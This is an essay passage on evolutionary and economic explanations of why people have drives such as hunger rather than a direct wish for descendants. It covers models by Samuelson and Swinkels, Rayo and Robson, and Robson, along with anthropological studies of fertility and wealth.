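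It is harder to say how strong the added goal should be. If it is too weak, it will never outweigh the embarrassment of visiting a clinic, and if it is too strong, people will have children they cannot feed. Selection adjusts the strength of hunger and fear because they affect behaviour every day, but it would have far fewer occasions to adjust a goal that affects behaviour only once or twice in a lifetime. The goal might therefore be badly adjusted for a long time, and could easily do more harm than good.

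### Possible, but worth the cost?

Tooby and Cosmides may be right that nobody could literally maximise fitness. But nobody can literally maximise wealth either, and many people still spend their lives trying to get more of it. So the impossibility of maximising fitness does not explain why people lack the imperfect goal of increasing it. The disadvantages of having even that goal may still have outweighed the benefits.

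Brennan and Lo show how a species could remain poor at pursuing fitness even if it were possible to do better. They define intelligence as any positive correlation between an individual's behaviour and its reproductive success. A stronger correlation brings more offspring, but the attention, memory and planning behind it also reduce reproduction. Selection stops favouring more intelligence when a small increase would lose as many offspring as it gains. Brennan and Lo do not measure these losses in people, so their model establishes only that such a limit can exist.

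Selection would have favored the added goal only if people gained more surviving children from opportunities their drives would have missed than they lost by having the goal.

The energy a brain uses probably accounts for little of that loss. Our ancestors already had brains that could plan hunts and marriages, and they could have used the same brains to plan for descendants. The energy a large brain needs may explain why so few animals reason as people do, but not why people use their reasoning to get money and status rather than descendants.

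Lost time was probably a bigger drawback. Alexander calls conscious time expensive and suggests this is one reason people do so much without conscious thought. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that parents lose surviving children in proportion to the waking time they waste. In the previous section's example, the wish for descendants had an average benefit of 0.02 per cent. That is equivalent to less than 12 seconds of a sixteen-hour day, so anyone who spent longer than that a day thinking about descendants would have lost more than they gained.

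But if the wish gave one person in a hundred three surviving children instead of two, the average benefit would be 0.5 per cent, which is worth almost five minutes a day. A goal that people seldom thought about could easily have taken less time than that, though it is much less clear that it could have taken less than 12 seconds.

The result therefore depends mostly on how often our ancestors met good opportunities that their drives led them to ignore. Sperm banks and surrogacy make the case against the cost view seem very strong, but no ancestor could use them. The modest claim is also not really a rival to the explanation based on ancestral conditions. If the goal was not worth its cost because it had so little use, that is reading (b) from the previous section with that cost included.

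Samuelson warns that an evolutionary explanation of a taste must have more content than the statement that people have the taste. The view that computing fitness takes too many resources risks failing this test, because one can give the same explanation for any ability people lack.

Samuelson's own model of bargaining shows how the burden of computation can lead to a prediction. Its agents play several kinds of game, and each additional step in their decision procedures lowers their payoff, so they use the same procedure for different games. This can explain why people refuse low offers in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets any if the other refuses. Samuelson cites experiments in which people accept equally unequal results in other games, which they should refuse if they simply disliked inequality.

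The view that fitness is too hard to compute can be tested in a similar way. If the difficulty of the calculation stopped people from pursuing descendants, they should pursue them when the calculation is easy. A man can very easily work out that donating sperm could give him more descendants, yet few men are interested. So the difficulty cannot be what stops people now. It could have mattered only in the past, by affecting which motives people inherited.

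Samuelson also suggests that Nature might not have been able to code the right utility function, and the ease of modern calculations does not answer this. A gene cannot contain the idea of a descendant. It would have to alter the growth of the brain so that a person who later learned what children are would want more of them. The desire for status suggests that genes can sometimes produce desires of this kind, but nobody knows how hard it would have been to produce one for descendants.

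### Alexander's imagined scenarios

Alexander proposes that people do weigh reproductive costs and benefits, without knowing it, by imagining what would happen if they acted in different ways. They also learn of scenarios that others have imagined, and copy people who succeed and not those who fail. They judge success by wealth, power and rank, which through most of human history led to better mates and more resources for raising children. Someone who does this may never think about reproduction and may strongly deny any interest in it. Dunbar and Alexander (2013), in *Evolution of Human Intelligence*, describe the ability to imagine such scenarios as a kind of mental play, in which people build and rearrange alternative social strategies.

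Alexander illustrates this with his father, a farmer who took up practices nobody else in the community had used. He planted along the contours of the land, laid out grass waterways, and grew black locust trees on poor ground for fence posts. He got his ideas from farming magazines and university circulars and considered which would suit his own land, while his neighbours watched to see what worked. Alexander says that nobody has genes for grass waterways, but he still expects innovations like these to increase, on average, the reproduction of those who adopt them. Some do fail. The locust trees, for example, failed when wood-boring beetles arrived about ten years later.

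Alexander also points out that selection can prepare an organism for things its ancestors never met. The immune system, for example, produces antibodies against substances that are new to the species. He thinks conscious planning similarly prepares people for new social situations.

His proposal largely avoids the problem that fitness is too hard to compute, because comparing options by money and rank is much easier than comparing them by descendants. But it explains the gap less well than it first seems to. A mind that weighed reproductive benefits, even unconsciously, should find a sperm bank attractive. If it weighs only wealth, power and rank, then reproduction explains why this way of judging spread, but people do not take reproduction into account when they choose.

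Alexander could reply that sperm donors gain no status, so men who imagine donating do not find it appealing. That may well be true, but we would also expect it if people had separate drives and did not care about fitness. Alexander disagrees more with Tooby and Cosmides about how well the old ways of judging work today. He thinks that human minds evolved mainly to deal with other people, and that social life has changed less than many researchers suppose.

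His way of explaining apparent failures also makes his proposal difficult to test. He suggests that before the public paid much attention to cancer, cigarettes may have increased smokers' reproduction on the whole by improving their status. This is possible, but he does not compare how many children smokers and non-smokers had, and Symons's description of Efe smokers suggests the opposite.

### Wanting a child to do well and wanting descendants

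In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson compare motives more systematically, by asking whether a motive was available for selection to act on, how reliably it produces the useful behaviour, and how much energy it requires. They use these criteria to argue that selection probably did not make parents look after their children purely for the parents' own pleasure. The same criteria can help us compare a mother who wants her child to do well with one who wants descendants.

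The wish for a child to do well could probably have evolved much earlier than the wish for descendants, because selection could build on the way mammals already fed and protected their young long before anyone could think about future generations. A wish for descendants requires at least the idea of having more or fewer children, and it would be of little use to someone who did not know what causes pregnancy. Once people understood both, a wish for more children would not have been such a large step.

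Reliability depends on the situation. If a child has a fever in the night, a mother who wants the child to do well only has to notice that something is wrong. A mother who wants descendants also has to believe that looking after this child will increase their number. If she wrongly decides that the child will die anyway, she may go back to sleep and lose a child who could have lived.

In other cases, wanting descendants leads to more surviving children than caring about each child does. Suppose a mother has three children and too little food. If she shares it equally, each child has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, so 1.5 survive on average. If she feeds only two, each of those has a 90 per cent chance and the third dies, so 1.8 survive on average. A mother who wants descendants has a reason to feed only two, which a mother who cares about each child will find very hard to do.

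But if she has misjudged the shortage, and equal shares would have given each child an 80 per cent chance, she will have 1.8 survivors on average when she could have had 2.4. She gains 0.3 of a child when she is right and loses 0.6 when she is wrong, so the policy increases her average number of survivors only if she is right more than two-thirds of the time. Someone who cannot judge shortages that well will leave more descendants if she just loves her children.

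There is no clear reason why wanting descendants should take much more energy than wanting one's children to do well, since a mother with either wish needs a similar brain to recognise her children and plan how to feed them. The mother who wants descendants may spend more time deliberating, but she could avoid most of this if she also loved her children and let that feeling guide their daily care. She would then usually behave like a mother who only wanted her children to do well.

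The two wishes differ most over children who do not exist yet. Wanting his existing children to do well gives a man no reason to donate to a sperm bank, but wanting descendants does.

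## The view that selection held information individuals lacked

A person who wanted descendants and was smart enough to plan for them would still need to know what leads to having them. Several economists think people have drives because individuals lack this knowledge. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) ask why rational people care about food for its own sake, when they could have wanted only offspring and eaten as a means to having them.

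On this view, selection and the individual have different information. The taste for fatty food reflects the experience of many generations. A hunter cannot inherit knowledge of where the deer are this morning, but he can find out for himself. If he inherits the taste and uses his own eyes to satisfy it, he benefits from both kinds of information.

Selection "holds" information only in the sense that people's tastes reflect which of their ancestors left more descendants. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) give the example that selection can adjust how much people like carrots, however complicated the chemistry, but would have vastly more difficulty producing a brain that innately knows about vitamin A and its effects on the body. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that a summary of even today's rather basic knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands of pages.

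The same applies to choosing a partner. Rayo and Robson cite evidence that people like the smell of partners whose immune systems are compatible with their own, so they can choose well without knowing that the match affects their children's health.

### Nature as principal and the individual as agent

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal depends on an agent who knows things the principal does not, and has to give the agent suitable incentives. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) gives the example of a firm whose owner sees only its profits, while the manager knows the daily business and how hard he works. The economist Kenneth Binmore suggested in 1994 thinking of nature as the principal and the individual as the agent. The analogy is loose because an owner, unlike nature, cannot shape what the agent enjoys.

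Describing evolution as a designer is also only a way of speaking. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) say they do not believe evolution literally solves a maximisation problem. They assume that utility functions are heritable and that mutation produces a rich enough variety of them. The function whose bearers leave the most descendants will then take over, and economists can identify it by asking what a designer would have chosen. This method shows which function would take over if it arose, but cannot establish that it ever did.

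Rayo and Robson compare several ways people might have come to choose well. If people were born knowing everything that could be learned from their ancestors' successes and failures, they would need only a wish for offspring. If they had a fixed response to every possible circumstance, they would be automatons and would not need to want anything in particular. Rayo and Robson find both possibilities unrealistic. They think people inherit tastes that reflect ancestral experience, and try to satisfy them using what they learn about their surroundings.

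This division of labour works well when circumstances change quickly. Robson and Samuelson note that selection has not had time to give anyone a taste for queuing at a drive-through restaurant, but people queue there because they are hungry. Robson and Robalino describe a forager who has to decide how much time to spend on each food and where to look. She needs an inherited taste for variety because the benefits of a balanced diet may appear too slowly for her to notice, but she has to learn for herself where to look because the best place may change from month to month.

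### Births are too rare to learn from

Robson (2001) argues in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that nobody has enough children to learn what helps them reproduce by trying different things and counting the results. Someone who judged each food or habit by the number of children that followed would often be misled by chance, whereas an inherited taste draws on the experience of a great many people.

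Robson and Robalino give an example with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has the reverse probabilities. A person tries each option once, then commits to whichever produced more offspring, or tosses a coin if they tied. A produces more with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the two tie with probability 4/9, so the person commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3 and to B, the worse option, with probability 1/3.

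Someone born with a preference for A will have 5/3 offspring on average, or about 1.67. Leaving aside any born during the trials, the experimenter will average 2/3 × 5/3 + 1/3 × 4/3 = 14/9, or about 1.56. The inborn preference therefore gives a 7 per cent advantage. If that advantage persisted for 50 generations, the ratio of people with the preference to experimenters would grow about 31-fold.

Real differences are usually much harder to detect. Suppose that a woman has a 0.30 chance of giving birth in any year if she eats mostly roots, and a 0.33 chance if she eats more fish. That is 10 per cent more births, which is an enormous advantage by the standards of natural selection. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need about

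n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

years of observation for each diet, where p is the average of the two birth rates and d is the difference between them. With p = 0.315 and d = 0.03, n comes to roughly 3,800 person-years per diet. If each woman has twenty fertile years, that is the entire reproductive lives of about 190 women on each diet.

The woman could choose between the diets without a researcher's level of confidence, by trying each for ten years and following whichever had gone better. She would pick the better one only about 56 times in 100, and by then her fertile years would be over. A heritable taste for fish can spread without anyone noticing the difference. In a population of 2,000 women, half of whom have the taste, a single generation includes 20,000 person-years with it and 20,000 without. The women with the taste tend to have more daughters, and some of those daughters inherit it.

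Sex is an even clearer example. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2 per cent of the time. At that rate, a couple who had sex 34 times would have about an even chance of having no baby (0.98^34 ≈ 0.50). If they had to learn from births that sex was worth having, they might well give up.

Even a count of births would not be enough, because fitness also depends on what happens to later generations. Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, give the example of herders in the dry north of Kenya. Goat herds grow about three times as fast as camel herds, but a household that keeps only goats has a 0.4 per cent chance of lasting in the long term, compared with almost 70 per cent for a household with a mixed herd, mostly of camels. A household that tried keeping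 only goats might not survive long enough to learn that a mixed herd was safer.

The herders prefer mixed herds anyway. Price and Jones argue that selection has made people give extra weight to bad outcomes, but herders can also see what happens to their neighbours. In principle, people could pool their experience of births too. A community with 100 women of childbearing age would need about 77 years to gather enough evidence to compare the two diets, and someone would have to keep count for three generations while nothing else changed.

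The small-sample argument therefore explains well why people need inherited tastes when the effects on reproduction are modest. It's much weaker when the effects are large, because the amount of observation needed falls with the square of the difference. If eating fish doubled the yearly chance of a birth from 0.30 to 0.60, about 44 person-years per diet would be enough, which a few sisters could supply between them. A man also needs no experiment to know that fathering 25 children through sperm donation would give him more children than fathering none.

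### Robson's slot machine

Robson (2001) develops the argument further in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, using a mathematical model of a "two-armed bandit", a slot machine with two levers whose payouts the player does not know. Each pull provides some amount of consumption, such as food, which determines the rate at which offspring arrive. The player values each amount according to the offspring it is expected to bring. He alternates between the levers until one is ahead by a set amount, then sticks with it. Given enough pulls, no other way of playing leads to more offspring.

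The philosopher of economics Jack Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson gives no evidence that our ancestors ever faced a problem like this one. He also thinks the rule is less simple than Robson suggests, because the player has to keep a running total. A creature with a worse memory might stay with a lever after a good result and switch after a bad one, and so could go back and forth forever.

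Vromen concludes that Robson has explained the advantages of memory and reasoning but taken the utility function for granted. This is awkward for Robson, who thinks preferences evolved before a high degree of rationality. Vromen also argues that Robson is wrong about whether inborn responses or deliberate choice takes more computation.

Robson describes an experiment that weakens the point about memory. Great tits, which are small songbirds, chose between two options with unknown chances of success. They gave up some immediate reward to find out more, and ended up within 5 per cent of the theoretical maximum. So an animal does not need anything like human intelligence to do well at this kind of problem. Vromen is right that the slot machine is an odd model of ancestral life, but the small-sample argument requires only that people have few children and that chance has a large effect on how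 many.

### When a drive corrects a mistake

Samuelson and Swinkels ask how strong a drive should be in someone who also cares about reproducing. Their agent chooses once whether to accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. He succeeds with probability p if he accepts and q if he rejects, where success might mean surviving long enough to reproduce. He does not know p or q but receives a signal about each, and he has to use the same rule to turn every signal into an estimate. This restriction represents the fact that nobody is born knowing how far to trust each kind of evidence.

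Give the agent a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure, plus a bonus B for accepting, whatever happens afterwards. He then accepts if

B + (estimated p − estimated q) > 0

If B is zero, he cares only about success. A positive B works like a drive, for example the pleasure of eating. Samuelson and Swinkels's Proposition 1 says that the bonus which leads to the most success satisfies

E(p − q | estimated p − estimated q = −B) = 0

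The left side is the true advantage of accepting, averaged over the occasions when the bonus exactly cancels the disadvantage the agent sees and leaves him indifferent. If accepting is better on average on those occasions, a slightly larger bonus would improve his choices, and if it is worse, a slightly smaller one would. His beliefs on other occasions do not matter, because a small change in the bonus would not change what he does then.

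An agent who interprets his signals correctly therefore needs no bonus. When two options look equally good to him, they are equally good on average, so B = 0. An appetite for food would only make him sometimes eat when he would do better not to. Samuelson and Swinkels say that someone who fully understood the world would do strictly better desiring only descendants than also desiring food and sex.

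They also work through an example in which a drive does help. Suppose p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The true value of q is always 1/3, but his signal about it is a random number between 0 and 1, which he takes at face value. He therefore knows how dangerous it is to get a meal, but has no useful information about how dangerous it is to stay hungry.

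Without a bonus, he accepts whenever p is higher than the random number, which happens with probability p. His overall chance of success is

∫₀¹ [p × p + ⅓(1 − p)] dp = 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.500

He turns down too many meals because he thinks going hungry gives him a 1/2 chance of success on average, when it really gives him 1/3. If he estimates the advantage of accepting as t, the true advantage averages 1/6 + t/2. This is zero when t = −1/3, so the best bonus is 1/3. With that bonus, his chance of success rises by 2/81, to about 0.525. If he had known q, he would have accepted whenever p was above 1/3, and his chance of success would have been 5/9, or about 0.556.

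If he enjoyed eating but did not care about success at all, he would accept every meal and would succeed half the time, because p averages 1/2.

| What the agent wants | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Success only | 0.500 |
| To eat, whatever happens | 0.500 |
| Success, with a bonus of 1/3 for eating | 0.525 |
| Success only, when he knows q | 0.556 |

In this example, the drive and the desire for success are equally useful alone and more useful together. The bonus recovers four-ninths of what the agent loses through ignorance. Samuelson and Swinkels add that a drive can be useful even if the agent's estimates of both options are right on average, because he may still be wrong when he is undecided. In one such case, the best bonus is negative, so the agent should feel some reluctance.

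The less reliable the agent's information, the stronger the drive should be. Suppose that when he estimates the advantage of accepting as t, the true advantage averages a + bt. The best bonus is then a/b. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the bonus is 0.2. If his estimates are less reliable and b falls to 0.1, the bonus rises to 1, and he will accept regardless of his estimate, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people cannot choose to stop blinking for more than a few seconds, since they are unlikely ever to have good evidence that stopping would be a good idea.

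The model can also explain temptation. Our ancestors could often judge whether a particular hunt was dangerous, but a few good years told them little about the chance of famine. It was therefore better for their beliefs to influence whether they went hunting than whether they ate meat already in front of them. People would behave this way if seeing food and not eating it made them feel worse, which could explain why some move a bowl of cashews out of reach. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that such inner conflict is useful and does not arise simply from a mismatch with modern conditions. If they are right, people's struggles with their appetites are not good evidence that those appetites are out of date.

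### How far a drive should bend a choice

Rayo and Robson's model shows how an inherited taste can combine ancestral evidence with a person's own. Suppose x is how much fatty food someone tries to get each week, and σ is the amount that would really be best. In one of their examples, the number of offspring, y, falls as the person moves away from the best amount:

y = −(x − σ)²

Here y is measured relative to the most offspring the person could have, so it is at most zero. Ancestral experience gives an estimate s of the right amount, σ, and the person's own evidence gives an estimate t. Both estimates are unbiased but imprecise. If λ is the ancestral estimate's share of their total precision, someone who had both estimates would do best to choose λs + (1 − λ)t.

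But the person knows only t. If offspring are all that he cares about, he will choose t and make no use of what his ancestors' lives could have taught him. Rayo and Robson show that he will make the best choice if he has this utility function instead:

U = y − [λ/(1 − λ)](x − s)²

The second term is a drive towards the amount that ancestral experience favours. Since he expects σ to be t, his expected utility, apart from a constant, is

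−(x − t)² − [λ/(1 − λ)](x − s)²

This is highest when its slope is zero:

(x − t) + [λ/(1 − λ)](x − s) = 0

Multiplying by 1 − λ and rearranging gives x = λs + (1 − λ)t, the value he would have chosen if he had known both estimates.

Suppose the ancestral estimate is four times as precise as his own, so λ = 0.8 and the drive has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If s = 10 and t = 5, he will choose 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. Without the drive he would have chosen 5. By his own evidence, 9 is worse than 5 by (9 − 5)² = 16 units, so he seems to be giving up offspring for food. In slides for a talk on the model, Rayo and Robson say that caring about anything other than offspring implies that "we sacrifice offspring for other goods". Here the sacrifice is only apparent, because 9 is the better choice given both estimates together.

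A drive should therefore be strong where individuals are poor judges, even if what it governs isn't especially important to fitness. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are more dangerous overall because hikers have to cross so many. A strong inborn fear of bears does little harm because hikers seldom have a good reason to approach one, but they often have good reasons to cross a river and are in the best position to judge them. The anecdote fits the model, but it is weak evidence because most evolutionary accounts of fear would also predict a fear of large animals with fangs.

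The model also allows for mismatch. Suppose conditions change so that the best amount of fatty food is 2, and the person's own evidence correctly indicates this. If he still has the old drive, he will choose 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, even though he wants offspring and knows that 2 would be better for having them. Rayo and Robson (2013), in a later version of *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, say their model implies that people in modern times make systematically biased choices. They use it to help explain the demographic transition, in which birth rates fell as incomes rose.

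### The wish for offspring that remains

These models explain why people would have drives in addition to a wish for offspring, but not why they would lack the wish. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, the agent must get some utility from reproductive success, because without it he would ignore his own estimates. In Rayo and Robson's example, the wish for offspring disappears only if the person's own evidence is worthless compared with that of his ancestors.

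Someone who wants descendants should be interested in new ways of having them. Samuelson and Swinkels say that people need to get utility from an action itself only to the extent that they do not understand where it leads. For example, people need no special taste for courtship if they like sex and know that courtship leads to it. By the same reasoning, a man needs no special taste for sperm banks if he wants offspring and knows what sperm banks do. The models therefore seem to predict that people will search inventively for ways to have more descendants, which they do not do.

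One possible reply is that people do wish for more descendants, but other drives outweigh the wish. That may partly explain why couples with absorbing careers have small families. It explains much less convincingly why so few men apply to be sperm donors, since even a weak wish for offspring should have some influence when acting on it requires so little sacrifice.

Rayo and Robson's model suggests a better answer. They point out that their way of dividing utility into offspring and other things is not unique. In their model, offspring depend only on what the person does and on the state of the world, so we can replace y with −(x − σ)². With λ = 0.8, the utility function becomes

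U = −(x − σ)² − 4(x − s)²

This no longer mentions offspring. It could describe someone who wants to eat the amount that suits present conditions but is also drawn to the amount that suited his ancestors. He would make the same choices as someone who wanted offspring and had a taste for fat. Rayo and Robson make only the mathematical point, but it implies that drives alone could have served hunter-gatherers just as well. If so, selection would not have favoured people who wanted offspring over people who did not.

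The two kinds of people would behave differently only if something changed the number of their offspring without affecting anything else they wanted. Suppose a clinic offers 25 extra offspring, so that y = −(x − σ)² + 25 for anyone who accepts. The offer will greatly interest a man who wants offspring, but not one who has only the two drives. The two would also respond differently to contraception, which Rayo and Robson single out among the modern changes that may have stopped the old mechanism from being optimal.

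Robson's slot-machine player is already a person of the second kind. He values only consumption, which works because only consumption affects how many offspring he has. Robson and Samuelson likewise say that "fitness" in their model may stand for things such as food and status, which have helped people reproduce for a very long time. So although economists often write as if the individual wanted offspring, their equations can usually describe someone who has never thought about having them.

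This answers the objection, but it also means the models cannot explain the gap by themselves. They are equally consistent with men who would seek out sperm banks and men who would ignore them. If both kinds did equally well in the past, something else must have determined which kind evolved. Rayo and Robson suggest that it may have been "harmless phylogenetic happenstance" that humans evolved tastes of this sort rather than some more direct way of choosing well. A more specific possibility, from Yudkowsky, is that the drives came first and people then used reasoning to satisfy them.

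The equivalence also requires the drives to respond to every local fact that affects how many children survive, just as a wish for offspring would. Hunger may come close to this for food. It is harder to believe that any set of drives led to the best choice when a woman had to decide whether to leave her husband, or whether to join a distant group where more children survived. If she knew something relevant that none of her drives responded to, a wish for offspring could have led her to a better choice, much as the desire for success raised the agent's chances from 0.500 to 0.525 in Samuelson and Swinkels's example.

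Vromen questions whether people have utility functions of this kind. He thinks Robson considers only two possibilities, an automaton with fixed responses and a rational individual with fixed preferences. Evolutionary psychologists such as Cosmides and Tooby propose a third, in which people have many specialised mechanisms that respond to different situations. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues similarly argue that people use "fast and frugal heuristics", simple rules that need little information. Such mechanisms can produce new desires as well as new beliefs, so people can behave flexibly without having fixed preferences.

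On that account, people do not need a general wish for offspring. The wish that remains in the economists' equations might then come from how they chose to describe the mind, and we should not expect to find it in real people. Vromen does not prove that the mind works this way, and he allows that Robson's conclusions may all be right. People do weigh very different things against each other, as when a hungry man decides how much danger to risk for a meal, and economists can reasonably describe that with a utility function.

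Much of the small-sample argument holds under either account, because a specialised mechanism can reflect the experience of past generations as well as a utility function can. The two accounts differ in what they imply people will do when they can have more children without giving up much else they want. If even a weak wish for offspring remains, people should tend to have more children.

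## The view that people do pursue reproductive success when conditions allow

Since the 1970s, anthropologists have counted children in villages and camps around the world to find out whether people who could raise larger families do. In societies without modern contraception, they usually do. Researchers in this field, human behavioural ecology, expect people to adjust to local conditions in ways that tend to raise their fitness, whatever they consciously want. If this is right, the gap between what people do and what would leave them more descendants may be mostly a product of modern societies.

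### Adjusting without aiming

*The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016) traces this approach to the ornithologist David Lack, who proposed that birds lay the number of eggs that will give them the most young they can feed. Researchers test this by moving hatchlings between nests, so that some parents have more to feed and others fewer. In some species, parents with their original number raise the most surviving young. Kestrels with extra chicks raise more young that season, but are then less likely to live to breed again. Researchers explain this without assuming that kestrels want descendants or think about next year.

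Behavioural ecologists study people in much the same way. They work out which behaviour would raise fitness most in a particular place, then see what people do there. According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* (Stulp, Sear and Barrett, 2016), this method assumes that few constraints stop people from finding the best course of action.

Gibson and Lawson (2015), in *Applying Evolutionary Anthropology*, give the example of Cree Ojibwa hunters in northern Canada. Guns made hunting faster and more reliable, and the hunters began to take more kinds of animal. Snowmobiles then made it much easier to find game, and the hunters went back to pursuing only one or two species. Models of efficient foraging predict both changes, even though guns and snowmobiles did not exist in the Pleistocene. But the models measure success in food, and the hunters could respond this way without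 caring how many grandchildren they would have.

Most behavioural ecologists do not claim that people have a fitness goal. Gibson and Lawson call it a misunderstanding to think that people strategise about fitness, consciously or unconsciously, rather than pursue things like status and sexual partners. Stulp and colleagues agree with Tooby and Cosmides that nobody has a general-purpose mechanism for maximising fitness, and they think most other behavioural ecologists agree too.

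Alexander goes further in *Evolution, Social Behavior, and Ethics*. He suggests that people behave as if they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness, but have evolved to reject this goal when asked about it. He thinks we can test the idea by seeing whether people unaware of his predictions behave as he expects. His view fits people's refusal of Soares's two offers, but he would have to explain why they have so few children.

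The dispute with evolutionary psychologists such as Symons, Tooby and Cosmides is therefore mostly about how often people's motives still raise their fitness, and whether researchers learn anything by checking. Some evolutionary psychologists dismissed the checking as "counting babies", because people now live in conditions so unlike those of the past. Turke replied that learning where behaviour raises fitness and where it does not can help identify the cues people respond to. Stulp and colleagues rightly add that mismatch is only an assumption without such measurements, although researchers cannot determine what parents wanted from the number of children they had.

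### Wealth, wives and children

In the late 1970s, the anthropologist William Irons proposed that the things people strive for in a given society, such as cattle or high office, tend to help them reproduce. To test this, researchers have to find out what people want and then whether those who get it have more children. Turke and Betzig (1985), for example, used observations and interviews on Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll with 446 inhabitants, to establish that people there valued resources and positions of status and sought them whenever possible.

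Irons studied the Yomut Turkmen, herders and farmers in northern Iran, and found that richer men had more surviving children. Borgerhoff Mulder found the same among the Kipsigis, who farm and keep livestock in Kenya. A Kipsigis man pays bridewealth to his bride's family, so a man with more animals can afford more wives. She also found that men varied these payments much as a model of fitness-maximising behaviour predicted.

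Wealth seems to lead to children in a similar way among the Turkana, Kenyan herders who also pay bridewealth in livestock. In *Socioeconomic status effects on health vary between rural and urban Turkana*, 42 per cent of married men in herding communities reported having more than one wife, compared with 9 per cent in towns.

Wealth can also make a large difference where men have one wife at a time. *Natural Selection on Female Life-History Traits in Relation to Socio-Economic Class* gives these averages for 704 women in pre-industrial populations:

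| Household | Age at marriage | Births | Surviving children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 23.0 | 7.38 | 4.27 |
| Middle | 25.2 | 6.33 | 3.50 |
| Poor | 28.2 | 4.60 | 2.01 |

Women in rich households had 60 per cent more births than women in poor ones, and about 58 per cent of their children survived, compared with 44 per cent of poor women's children. They therefore had more than twice as many surviving children (1.60 × 1.32 ≈ 2.1). Much of the difference in births probably arose because rich men married women who were about five years younger.

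Kaplan and Lancaster (2003), in *An Evolutionary and Ecological Analysis of Human Fertility*, conclude that people with more resources or power consistently had greater reproductive success in studies of pre-industrial societies. Hunter-gatherers own little, but social ties may play a similar role. In *Competition for Cooperation*, hunter-gatherers with more people to rely on for food had better health and higher fertility.

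These correlations do not prove that wealth leads to children, because children in farming and herding families work from an early age and can make a household richer. Even if it does, the parents may not have been pursuing children. A man may marry a second wife because he wants cattle, prestige and sex, and the children will follow. *Socioeconomic status determines sex-dependent survival of human offspring* reports that rich families in one polygynous African society registered more newborn sons, and that their sons were heavier and less likely to die. This pattern raises the parents' fitness, because a rich man's son can have many more children than his daughter can. The paper leaves open whether any of it is conscious.

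A better test of cause and effect comes from southern Ethiopia, where some Arsi Oromo villages got water taps and women spent less time and energy carrying water. Gibson and Lawson describe a study of 2,000 households over 15 years, in which the taps led to higher birth rates and shorter gaps between births, but also to more malnutrition among the children. Few of these women used modern contraception, and the energy they saved went into having children. But the increase in births came mostly from a change in the women's bodies and did not require anyone to want a larger family.

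### Birth spacing and the missing optimum

The best-known study in the field concerns the !Kung, hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari Desert, whose women usually gave birth about four years apart. Having children more often might not have given them more descendants. !Kung women carried their small children on long walks to gather food, so a woman with two young children had a much heavier load. The anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones found that children born close together were much more likely to die.

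Long gaps between births could lead to more surviving children. Suppose a woman has twenty fertile years. If she gives birth every four years, she has five children, and if 60 per cent survive, she raises three. If she gives birth every two years, she has ten children, but if only 28 per cent survive, she raises 2.8 on average.

The !Kung may also adjust the gap between births to local dangers. According to *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* (2025), mothers carry their children for longer where there are more predators, which delays the next conception. If so, a mother could make this adjustment just by trying to keep the child she already has safe.

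Later researchers looked for a similar optimum in the total number of births. If s(n) is the share of children who survive when a woman has n of them, the number of surviving children is

R = n × s(n)

For example, if each child's chance of survival is s(n) = 0.9 − 0.05n, where n is the number of births, a woman with six births raises 3.6 children on average, a woman with nine raises 4.05, and a woman with twelve raises 3.6 again. Nine is the optimum, so a woman who stops at six raises fewer children than she could, even though each additional birth lowers her other children's chance of survival.

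Few researchers have found such an optimum. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder report that studies of hunter-gatherers, including the !Kung themselves, found no trade-off between a woman's total births and her children's survival. In farming populations, children in larger families did die more often. Even so, in all but one study, the women with the most births still had the most surviving children.

This does not rule out an optimal number of births for each woman. Wealthier women can afford more births and better care, which may hide a trade-off that every woman faces. Parents who lose a child may also have another to replace it, so part of the link between large families and child deaths may exist because deaths lead to more births. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody has found a way to remove both. But the evidence gives little support to the idea that people in traditional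 societies limited their births to have more surviving children.

Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder think differences in fertility before the modern decline had more to do with women's physical condition. Women conceive less easily when they are undernourished, overworked or breastfeeding. This lower chance of conceiving protects them from pregnancies they might not survive. Later marriage and the search for a better partner can also reduce births.

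A trade-off does appear in some societies where families pass on land or animals. Among East African herders, men with more brothers tended to have fewer children, because the brothers competed for the livestock they needed to marry. In rural Ethiopia, men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children where sons inherited land, but siblings made little difference where the government had redistributed it. *Are elder siblings helpers or competitors?* reports that women with more elder sisters also had fewer children.

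Parents could have avoided this competition by having fewer children, but they usually had just as many and favoured some over others. In many places the eldest son inherited everything, and his brothers were replacement heirs in case he died. This is probably as close as any traditional custom comes to a deliberate plan for having descendants, but a father who only wanted to keep the farm in the family would do the same.

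### The fall in births

The demographic transition is much harder to reconcile with the view that people adjust in ways that raise their fitness. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* describes it as a fall from more than five children per mother to fewer than three. In most of Europe, it began in the second half of the nineteenth century and lasted until about 1970. After that, women began to have their first child later, and births often fell below two per woman. Living standards were rising throughout, and people could have afforded more children.

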